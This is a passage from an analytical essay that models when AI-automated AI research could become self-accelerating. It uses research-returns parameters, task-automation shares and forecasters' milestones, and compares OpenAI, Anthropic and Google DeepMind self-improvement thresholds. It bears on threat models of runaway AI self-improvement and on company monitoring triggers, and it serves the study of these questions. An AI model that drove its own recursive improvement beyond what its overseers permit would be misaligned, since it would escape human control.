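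The companies also have the numbers that Whitfill and Wu had to guess. Yearly records of compute for experiments and for main training runs would replace the assumption of a constant one third. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These data would help separate the contribution of labour from that of compute, though records alone can't show what would have happened with a different division.

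Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. A company could run the same kind of test on AI labour by giving randomly chosen teams twice as many agents but no extra chips for experiments. If it repeated the test as its total number of agents grew, and the extra agents helped less each time, that would be a sign that σ is below one. The company would need to judge discoveries by their effect on efficiency, because a larger team can easily produce more changes without producing better models.

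Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves. Testing algorithms at large scale is the most expensive part, because checking whether an idea works at the frontier requires the compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

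## Ask whether any level of capability can be the threshold

The returns to research depend on how hard new ideas are to find and how much researchers duplicate each other's work, neither of which is a skill. If AI does all the research, progress slows down when *r* is 0.8, however good the AI is, and speeds up when *r* is 1.39. We could therefore object that no level of capability, even matching the best human researcher, can be the threshold at which a research loop becomes self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues partly make this objection when they criticise writers who treat full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

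Jones's equation makes the objection look stronger than it is, because it adds all researchers into a single total. This treats a more capable model as equivalent to some number of copies of a less capable one, regardless of which tasks each can do.

In practice, the level of capability does matter. Suppose an agent can write and debug code but can't tell which experiments are worth running. If a better algorithm lets the company run twice as many copies, it gets twice as much coding, but its researchers choose experiments no faster than before. Capability determines how much of the research speeds up in this way. The value of *r* determines whether the feedback would be strong enough if AI did all of the research, so when *r* is above one, a loop can go from failing the test to passing it as AI learns to do more of the work.

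### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's crossover

Before anyone had measured growth rates, philosophers noticed that reaching a given level of skill might not start a runaway process. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument in numbered steps and called the proportionality thesis its "most crucial assumption". The thesis is that design ability rises in step with intelligence. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each generation gains less than the last, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers.

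Chalmers accepts that one might doubt the thesis for all possible systems and all the way to infinity. He points out that the argument only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system and for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, as long as those steps add up to superintelligence.

Nothing in the thesis singles out human level. A system far less intelligent than a person could start the process if it could design a significantly better one, although Chalmers finds it unclear whether any such system could exist. By the same logic, a system far above human level might fail to start it. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, divides the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that this quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and a claim that the growth will break the continuity of human history. A capability milestone gives a value of the quantity but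 leaves both claims open.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to naming a threshold in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). As AI gets better, it supplies more of the effort itself. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes Bostrom's "crossover" as the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions".

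The guide's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument includes a separate assumption that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Without that assumption, a system could pass the crossover and still slow down. The proportionality thesis fills the same gap in Good's argument.

*Superintelligence 6* also describes a loop that is nowhere near the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its employees spend only about 0.5 percent of their working time searching the web, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour and makes the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and drove their cars, and all of these got 10 percent better, the employees might become almost 10 percent more productive. The feedback from the same 10 percent improvement would then be about two hundred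 times as strong, because the improvement would reach nearly all of the work.

### If AI supplies a fixed share of research

To turn this into a threshold, let *H* be human research labour and *N* be AI labour, measured in the number of human researchers it is worth. As an illustration, suppose that they combine like this:

E = H^(1−s) × N^s

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. A 1 percent rise in AI labour raises research effort *E* by *s* percent, however much AI labour there already is. (This *s* is not the constant in E = sA earlier.) Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain how a formula like this can arise from automation. In the economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, production consists of many tasks, and the exponent on machines is the combined importance of the tasks machines have taken over. So *s* rises each time AI learns to do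 another research task, and it can serve as a measure of capability.

If the staff and the chips stay the same, *N* grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Putting the formula into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate = c × A^(λs−β)

The growth rate rises with *A* if λs is larger than β, or equivalently if *s* is larger than 1/*r*. With an *r* of 1.39, growth accelerates once AI supplies 72 percent of research. With an *r* of 0.8, AI would have to supply 125 percent, which is impossible, so no level of capability is enough.

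The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of *r*. It is 50 percent if *r* is 2, and 93 percent at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07. At the bottom of that estimate's 95 percent interval there is no threshold, and at the top AI needs to supply only 40 percent. If Bostrom's "mainly" means more than half, the crossover is the point where acceleration starts only if *r* is 2. For Google's search engine, with an *s* of about 0.005, acceleration would require an *r* above 200.

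The pace of improvement changes gradually as AI's share of the research passes 72 percent. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the values used in the 17-month example, each doubling takes 24 percent longer than the one before if AI supplies half the research. At 72 percent, each doubling takes as long as the one before, and at 90 percent, each takes 16 percent less time.

The objection fails in this simple case, as long as *r* is above one. A company could in principle list its research tasks, weight them by importance, and announce when AI could do 72 percent of them. But the calculation assumes that *s* stays constant as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

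### When the remaining tasks hold up the rest

A Cobb-Douglas function lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another without limit. If AI can write code but can't choose experiments, each doubling of the amount of code still raises research effort by the same percentage, even after the amount has grown a millionfold. It seems more likely that the company would eventually have all the code it can use.

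Aghion and colleagues replace Zeira's formula with one in which tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. They call this a "weak link" function because output depends most on whatever is scarcest. They built it to explain why farming and manufacturing, where machines have raised productivity most, account for a shrinking share of many rich economies. When automation makes a product cheaper, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so they spend more on things that machines can't yet make. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

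The machines' share of the economy then grows when machines take over new tasks and shrinks when the number of machines per worker rises. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which these two effects balance. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. In the long run people do almost none of the tasks, but they still receive about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Machines can therefore do nearly 100 percent of tasks while producing only one third of the value.

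Tadepalli applies this kind of function to AI research, with computing power in place of machines. In the resulting formula, *s* depends on the fraction of tasks that AI can do, written α, and also on the ratio of AI labour to human labour:

s/(1−s) = [α/(1−α)]^(1/σ) × (N/H)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value taken from the GATE model, because nobody has estimated σ for research. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as people do, the first factor on the right is 9^1.64, or about 37, and the second is 10^(−0.64), or about 0.23. Their product is 8.4, so *s* is 8.4/9.4, or 0.89, which easily passes the 72 percent test.

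If AI labour rises to 100 times human labour while AI can still do only the same tasks, *s* drops to 0.66. At 1,000 times, it drops to 0.31. The test result has changed from pass to fail even though the AI is as capable as before. The table gives *s* for other cases. I have marked none of them as typical because nobody knows α for a real company.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
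|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A loop that starts in the second row, with AI labour at ten times human labour, fails once the ratio passes about 63. With a fixed stock of chips, reaching that ratio takes fewer than three doublings of efficiency. If λ is again 1.40 and β 1.01, the growth rate peaks at about 28 percent above its starting value and then declines. By the time the ratio reaches 1,000, the growth rate is little more than half its starting value.

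Research output keeps rising, from 11 times what the people could produce alone to about 200 times. But it can never exceed about 370 times, even with unlimited AI labour, because people still have to do the last tenth of the tasks. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows as output approaches this ceiling.

### Why both efficiency and capability have to improve

The example holds capability at 90 percent while efficiency rises a hundredfold, which is unrealistic, because better algorithms usually also let AI do new tasks. Tadepalli lets both improve together and derives a condition for each. If η is the percentage by which AI labour per chip rises when the technology improves by 1 percent, and μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks falls, the conditions are:

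efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/[(1−σ)β] > 1

Efficiency returns are *r* applied to the cost of running AI researchers. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, that ceiling is 370. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both numbers are above one, and in the long run the smaller number determines how strongly it accelerates.

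The loop stuck at 90 percent shows why efficiency can't replace capability. Its *r* is 1.39, but its ceiling never moves, so its capability returns are zero.

Capability can't replace efficiency either, though for a different reason. If AI learns new tasks but each chip does no more work than before, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues found the same effect in their model of the whole economy. Automation spreads the stock of machines over more tasks, and it raises output only if there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task. In the research example, when AI labour is ten times human labour, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 100 percent raises output by about 0.1 percent. When AI labour is 1,000 times human labour, the same increase in capability raises output almost fivefold.

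Neither condition requires full automation. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain that only people can do, and acceleration continues as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. With σ at 0.61, the share has to fall by about 24 percent each time cumulative research effort doubles. A fall from 40 percent to 30 meets the condition as well as a fall from 4 percent to 3, because the condition depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, not on how many it has already taken over.

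The level of capability still affects how long a loop can accelerate before a failed condition slows it down. If AI could do 99 percent of the tasks and never learned another one, the loop would eventually slow down, like the loop at 90 percent. But with the same λ and β, that wouldn't happen until AI labour was about 30,000 times human labour, and by then progress would be about ten times as fast as at the start. Someone planning for the next few years might reasonably care more about this temporary acceleration than about the long-run condition the loop fails.

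### Measuring how fast AI takes over tasks

No company publishes a full list of its research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's measurements of "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days.

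To turn this into a share of tasks, we need to know how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to the human completion times for METR's test tasks and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Only 46 percent of the growth in horizons counts, because the test holds compute fixed and the rest of the growth came from larger training runs. On these figures, better software alone cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 69 percent a year. That share only has to fall by 28 percent a year to keep up with the growth in research staff.

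When both declines are expressed as continuous rates, the first is 3.45 times as fast as the second, so capability returns are 3.45. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

The interval is wide partly because the fit relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, so the 60 percent rule is an extrapolation for research tasks that take weeks. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour would reduce the estimated capability returns to about 1.4. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike a researcher's decision about which of two projects to drop. That decision may take ten minutes, but a model that can complete ten-hour programming tasks might still make it badly.

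Tadepalli then varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulated draws. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 percent, only efficiency did. Neither condition held in the remaining 7 percent. The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so other equally defensible ranges would give a different figure. Tadepalli warns that it "is not the probability" of an intelligence explosion.

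The more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. So anyone who argues that the loop is about to sustain itself because models can now complete much longer tasks is mostly giving evidence about the condition that was already more likely to hold.

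### Research judgement as the last bottleneck

Research judgement, or "taste", is the skill most often proposed as the single decisive one. It includes choosing which problems to work on and recognising which results to trust. Cunningham and colleagues give AI's lack of taste as one example of a reason human labour might remain a bottleneck after AI does much of the research.

The case for judgement as the threshold is strongest when AI can already do everything else. Suppose that the last 10 percent of tasks all require judgement, and that AI labour is already 1,000 times human labour. Once AI has good judgement, research output rises almost fivefold, the ceiling disappears, and *s* jumps from 0.31 to nearly 1. With an *r* of 1.39, the loop goes from slowing down to speeding up, so an observer could reasonably call judgement the threshold.

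With an *r* of 0.8, the same skill produces a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, discovery becomes about three and a half times as fast, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, the burst almost disappears, for the same reason that new skills added so little before.

A shortage of chips for experiments could also become the bottleneck. If experiments and labour are complements, research effort in Whitfill and Wu's model is limited even when AI perfectly replaces human researchers, including their judgement. Better judgement would waste fewer experiments, but a one-off saving would raise the limit without removing it.

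AI may also acquire judgement in some areas of research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, which they think is likely to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original. The improved process then accounts for only 9 percent of what is left, so another tenfold improvement would hardly help. Some processes also have a natural limit. Code that already gets 50 percent of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

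Chalmers says that a skill would have to be "self-amplifying" to drive the loop by itself, meaning that a system with more of it could create systems with proportionately more still. Programming ability is one of his examples. Judgement might qualify too, if a system better at choosing experiments can find ways to train a successor that chooses even better. Tadepalli's model doesn't properly cover this possibility, because it treats judgement beyond the best human's only as greater efficiency at a task AI can already do.

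If judgement is self-amplifying, it could matter more than any other skill. To find out whether it is, we would have to compare successive generations of AI and see how much an improvement in one generation's judgement improves the next generation's. Showing that an AI chooses experiments as well as an expert wouldn't be enough.

### One AI model at two companies

Imagine two companies that employ the same number of researchers and use the same AI model, which can do 90 percent of research tasks. The second company has ten times as many chips, so its AI labour is 100 times its human labour, compared with 10 times at the first. If *r* is 1.39 and σ is 0.61, the second company produces about six times as much research, but only the first passes the test for acceleration.

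To reach the threshold, AI has to be able to do about 81 percent of tasks at the first company and about 91 percent at the second. At a third company, with AI labour at 1,000 times human labour, it would have to be able to do about 96 percent.

A lower *r* could reverse the effect of having more chips. If *r* is 1.07, *s* has to be above 93 percent. The first company can't reach that even with an AI that does every task, because people still supply one eleventh of the total labour and their number doesn't grow. It would pass only once AI labour exceeded 14 times human labour. If *r* is 0.8, no company has a threshold.

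A capability threshold can therefore exist only for a given *r*, a given stock of compute and a given set of tasks that AI can't yet do. It also rises as the loop runs, because every gain in efficiency adds AI labour. With an *r* of 1.39, a model that can do 85 percent of tasks is above the first company's threshold today. After one doubling of efficiency it would be roughly at the threshold, and after two it would be below it, unless it had learned to do more of the research.

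## Convert a capability milestone into feedback

Suppose coding takes up 40 percent of the time in an AI research project, and an AI system then makes it instantaneous. The other 60 percent takes as long as before, so the project runs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Whether progress will accelerate depends on what the next improvement in AI adds, so this speedup alone doesn't show that it will.

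In this example it adds nothing, because coding already takes no time and a better coder can't save any more. The table shows the same project as coding gets faster.

| Speed of coding | Speed of the whole project | Gain from another 1 percent of coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00× | 0.40% |
| 2× | 1.25× | 0.25% |
| 10× | 1.56× | 0.06% |
| 100× | 1.66× | 0.01% |
| Instantaneous | 1.67× | 0 |

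The feedback through coding is strongest at the start and disappears by the time coding is fully automated. From then on, the pace depends on people doing the other 60 percent. If their number stays the same and β is 1.01, as in the 17-month example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency roughly halves the growth rate, so the extra speed from automating coding is gone before efficiency has doubled once.

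A one-time jump in research productivity permanently raises the growth rate of software efficiency only if ideas never get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrects an error about this in the group's earlier forecast for its scenario "AI 2027". The older model assumed, without the group noticing, that if AI made research twice as productive forever, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. Fixing this and lowering the estimated research speedup from weaker AI systems pushed the expected date of a superhuman coder about two years later.

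### Same names, different workers

Forecasters have defined several milestones on the way to fully automated AI research. The definitions differ in whom the AI has to match, how many copies have to run, and how much compute they may use.

| Milestone | Whom the AI has to match | Copies and speed | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | The company's best coder, on the coding tasks in AI research | 30 agents per human researcher, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast | 5% of the company's budget |
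| Superhuman AI researcher (AI 2027) | The best human AI researcher, on all research work | The same | The same |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Model) | The company's whole coding staff, working without AI | Enough to match their output | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Model) | A staff on which everyone has the research judgement of the best researcher | Enough to match their judgement | 1%, plus the coder's 5% |
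| ASARA (Eth and Davidson) | Any remote research worker at a leading AI company | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| ASARA (Davidson and Houlden) | Every researcher at an AI company, at equal ability | 30 copies per person, each thinking 30 times as fast | Not fixed |

The AI 2027 definitions come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which also defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Distance here is a ratio, so if the best researcher is worth four median ones, the superintelligent one is worth 4 × 4², or 64.

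The AI Futures Model uses the same name but measures the distance in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent researcher is nine above it. No human has ever been that far above the median, so any estimate of what the superintelligent researcher would contribute is an extrapolation.

"Superhuman AI researcher" also changed its meaning between the two forecasts. The older definition requires 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, while the newer one only requires matching the best people's productivity. Cunningham's survey of definitions confuses the two, listing the older wording under the newer model. The Automated Coder is close to Cotra's "parity" applied to coding alone, since the AI has to do as well without people as people do without AI.

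ASARA stands for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) call the term vague because a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. They assume 30 copies per person, each working at 30 times human speed, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They judge this ASARA to be less capable than AI 2027's superhuman researcher and probably closer to its superhuman coder. An AI that "fully automates AI research" on one definition may therefore fall short of the best human researcher on another.

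### Dividing the work by the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert their milestones into speeds. Their "progress multiplier" is how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI equal one week with it, when little compute can be added in either case. They assign a multiplier of 5 to a superhuman coder, 25 to a superhuman researcher, and 250 to a superintelligent researcher.

The first of these, a fivefold speedup, is well above the 1.67 in the coding example, even though a superhuman coder automates only coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make coding about 100 times as fast. If the saved time were the only benefit, coding would have to take up 81 percent of a project to make the whole project five times as fast. They get to 5 by also counting the ways almost unlimited coding help improves research, since researchers can run smaller and better experiments, choose among them more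 carefully, and waste less compute. A simple time budget leaves out these gains, so it can understate the speedup.

To get from a speed to an acceleration, they also estimate how many years people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next. Dividing those years by the multiplier gives roughly how long each step would take with AI.

| Step | Years for people alone (median) | Multiplier at the start | Years with AI |
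|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.76 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 | 0.38 |

Each step requires about five times as much work as the one before. The steps get shorter only because the multiplier grows at least as fast as the work. If the superintelligent researcher's multiplier were 100 instead of 250, the last step would take 0.95 years, longer than the step before it, even though the AI would meet the same definitions.

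(The division makes the steps too long, since the multiplier should rise during each of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation lets it rise, and its median dates for the milestones are four to five months apart. They also give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.)

Most of these inputs are judgements, according to a note added to the forecast in December 2025. The 19-year estimate in the second row has an 80 percent interval of 2.3 to 380 years. At a multiplier of 25, that becomes about a month to 15 years. Two people could agree on when a superhuman researcher arrived and that it made research 25 times as fast, and still disagree this much about what would happen next.

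### A superhuman researcher whose progress slows

The AI Futures Model splits AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Automated coding lets a company carry out its experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute, and then better coding helps less and less. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the model treats taste as the main thing that could keep progress accelerating after AI has replaced the researchers.

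*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment, gives the simplest version of this argument. It supposes that an AI matching the top human experts does enough research to double its own research taste, and then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, the improvement keeps accelerating. A shortage of experiments need not stop it, because a researcher with good enough taste could learn what it needs from experiments that others have already run.

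The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". In its model, three parameters decide whether one occurs:

- how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly AI moves up that scale as effective compute grows (effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms)
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

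The first two together give the rate at which better software raises the value of an experiment, and the third works against them. If AI taste moves up the scale quickly but the best human researchers are hardly better than the median, moving up adds little. If the best are worth ten times the median but AI taste moves up slowly, ideas may get harder faster than taste improves.

With the median parameters, there is no taste-only singularity. Even after AI has matched the best human researcher and made the whole research staff obsolete, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes about 20 percent longer than the last, because 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) is about 1.2. The older forecast used the same formula with 1/*r* in place of the fraction, so the new median corresponds to an *r* of 0.79. Taste would have to improve about 27 percent faster for each doubling to take as long as the last.

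That margin isn't wide, and the uncertainty is large. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the group's simulations. In 17 percent, they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the second parameter, which the group estimated from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various measures. This is better than a guess, but a skill with a clear score may improve much faster or much more slowly than the ability to choose a research direction.

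The full model also lets compute grow and coding keep improving, so progress can be very fast even without a taste-only singularity. With parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, 26 percent of simulations go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. (The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026.) Extra chips drive some of the fast cases, so the 38 percent is the better estimate of whether the software loop sustains itself.

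### 900 times the labour, eight times the speed

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company deploys their version of ASARA. They assume that compute stays constant and that the company never pauses to check safety or to let people catch up. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

The first is the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden put at between 2 and 32 times the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much ASARA would speed up AI progress, the researchers gave answers between 2-fold and 20-fold, with a typical value of 5. Their separate estimates for each source of speed came to 14 when combined. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the corresponding speed-ups for software alone are 10 and 28.

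The second is *r*, with the median of 1.2 and range of 0.4 to 3.6 given earlier. This *r* already allows for scarce experiment compute, so reducing it again for that reason would count the scarcity twice. The third is the distance to the limit of what software can do on a given stock of chips. They put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

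A fourth number, *p*, matters less. It is the elasticity of research speed with respect to AI labour, after allowing for duplicated work and for the compute that labour can't replace. Each doubling of software efficiency then changes the doubling time like this:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The size of the initial jump can be used to estimate *p*. If 900 times the labour makes research 8 times as fast, and the elasticity is constant, then 900^p = 8 and *p* is about 0.31. This requires a milestone defined by a specific amount of labour, which "AI that can do the job of a researcher" doesn't provide. It also gives only part of the feedback, because with *p* at 0.31, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.31, and the jump contains no information about β.

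Another weakness of the calculation is that the jump gives the *average* elasticity over the whole increase in labour, whereas acceleration depends on the elasticity that remains afterwards. In the coding example, making coding ten times as fast sped up the project 1.56-fold, for an average elasticity of 0.19, but a further 1 percent increase in coding speed would speed up the project by only 0.06 percent. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the two elasticities are equal because they assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between labour and compute. If compute is more of a bottleneck than that, feedback after the same 8-fold jump would be weaker.

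The simulation also lowers *r* by a constant amount with each doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to one a sixth of the way to the limit, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. The following figures come from the formula with a recent doubling time of 3 months, *p* at 0.3, and a limit 10 orders of magnitude away, or 33 doublings. A "year of AI progress" means the progress that software and compute together produce in a year at the recent pace.

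| Initial speed-up | Starting *r* | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

In the first row, the jump cuts the doubling time from 3 months to about 11 days. The acceleration that follows cuts it by only another 11 percent before the doubling time starts to rise again, so nearly all of the extra speed in that year comes from the one-time jump. Halving the jump reduces progress about as much as lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.8, a value at which the loop never accelerates. Without the limit, software in the first row would reach infinity in 11 months.

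Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

They also think it about 60 percent likely that progress accelerates after the jump. This has the same percentage as getting three years of progress in one year, but it is a different event. A small jump with *r* slightly above one can produce a fairly ordinary year, and a fizzle can produce a very fast one.

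They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. They conclude more broadly that progress over the year could easily be 3 times as fast as before and might be 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how people build AI.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies have written similar milestones into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it either works as a superhuman research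 scientist or sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The milestones in the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also combine replacing a worker with a rate of progress. Companies revise these policies often, so a claim about a new model needs checking against the version in force at the time. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

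| Threshold | What it names | What it compares with or holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An added worker: one research engineer per researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, first test | A skill: superhuman research | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical, second test | A rate: five times the pace of 2024 | Neither staff nor compute |
| Anthropic, lower level | A replaced worker: an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Neither cost nor number of copies |
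| Anthropic, upper level | A rate: two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 in one year | Neither staff nor compute |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A replaced team: any team at Google that works on improving AI | Roughly equal total cost |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A rate: progress well above the historical pace | Neither staff nor compute |

None of the seven is a test of self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's High level is the easiest to convert. Adding one engineer for every researcher at most doubles research labour, which makes research about 24 percent faster at an elasticity of 0.31. A model could therefore reach High with a fairly small effect on the pace of progress. It could also far exceed that level, since the definition sets no upper limit.

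The rate thresholds measure the speed of progress, which seems closer to what we want but doesn't show feedback. A company that made progress at five times the 2024 pace for a decade would pass OpenAI's second Critical test, even though its progress wouldn't be accelerating. It could also pass by buying chips. Anthropic's upper level has the same problem. It required a roughly thousandfold rise in effective compute in a year, which a company could reach with tenfold better algorithms and a hundredfold larger training run.

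Google DeepMind's automation threshold is the only one that holds cost roughly equal. This makes it similar to Cunningham and colleagues' "automatability" and much harder to meet with an impressive but very expensive demonstration. It doesn't measure how valuable the automated team's next improvement would be.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model, as High for AI self-improvement, which is the lower of OpenAI's thresholds. It rates the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra is High, but doubts that the added monitoring would be enough if it mattered most.

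OpenAI calls Astra the first High model it has deployed *externally*, so it may have had an earlier one internally, and the research loop runs on the company's internal models. Eth and Davidson argue for the same reason that outsiders would have to follow each company's research progress and evaluate its most powerful internal systems. Rules based on training compute would soon be out of date if software improved quickly on the same chips.

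### Early warning and late confirmation

The best reason to use milestones anyway is that people can test for them before anything has accelerated. A skill test takes days or weeks. Measuring acceleration takes several doublings, and in a fast loop those doublings are what people wanted to be warned about.

Confirmation from OpenAI's second Critical test could come late. In the 17-month example, the pace reaches ten times its starting value in month 17. The doublings keep getting shorter, so the pace becomes infinite after about 19 months. It reaches five times its starting value when a fifth of those 19 months is left, after about 15 months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have its confirmation after a little over 18 months. By then the pace would be more than twenty times its starting value and less than a month from becoming infinite. The example has no bottlenecks or limits,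 so a real loop would probably be slower. The skill test for a superhuman research scientist could give a much earlier warning, which may be why OpenAI included both.

A milestone also gives a company a definite point to act. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for spotting capability progress and then planning a response. Precautions are expensive, and a company in a race will be tempted to delay them until the danger is certain. According to Constantin, the extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, adds about 20 percent to compute costs. A company seems unlikely to pay that because a growth model gave an *r* of 1.07 with a wide interval.

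The trigger is only as useful as the response to it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when OpenAI published the April 2025 version, it hadn't yet worked out what it would do at the Critical levels. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards rather than halting, although it calls the model its first to reach Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). A company could respond the same way when a model reaches the top level for self-improvement.

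Milestones can also mislead in both directions. A system can pass one without any acceleration afterward, as the superhuman researcher does in the median case of the AI Futures Model. This false alarm may do little harm. If the jump alone makes research 8 times as fast, society has a great deal to prepare for regardless of *r*, and the precautions would probably be worthwhile.

The opposite error, assuming that progress won't accelerate until a milestone is reached, is worse. With an *r* of 1.39 and AI labour at ten times human labour, a company passes the test for acceleration once AI can do about 81 percent of its research tasks. The remaining 19 percent might include every decision about which experiments to run. Such an AI wouldn't be a superhuman researcher or an ASARA, and it couldn't replace a good research team, so a company that watched only for those milestones would have no reason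 to act. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, AI improves gradually from today's level to ASARA and software progress speeds up along the way, so a policy that starts only at full automation would miss the earlier acceleration.

A company could reduce both errors by measuring feedback as part of each milestone test. It could adapt the earlier experiment by giving half of its research teams a new model instead of extra agents, while the other half keep the old model. Suppose the new model represents one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and the teams using it make discoveries 20 percent faster. The elasticity through AI labour is then log₂(1.2), or about 0.26, and the loop accelerates only if β is below 0.26. Repeating the comparison with the next model would show whether the speedup is growing or shrinking. In the coding example it would shrink, even as the AI got closer to the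 milestone.

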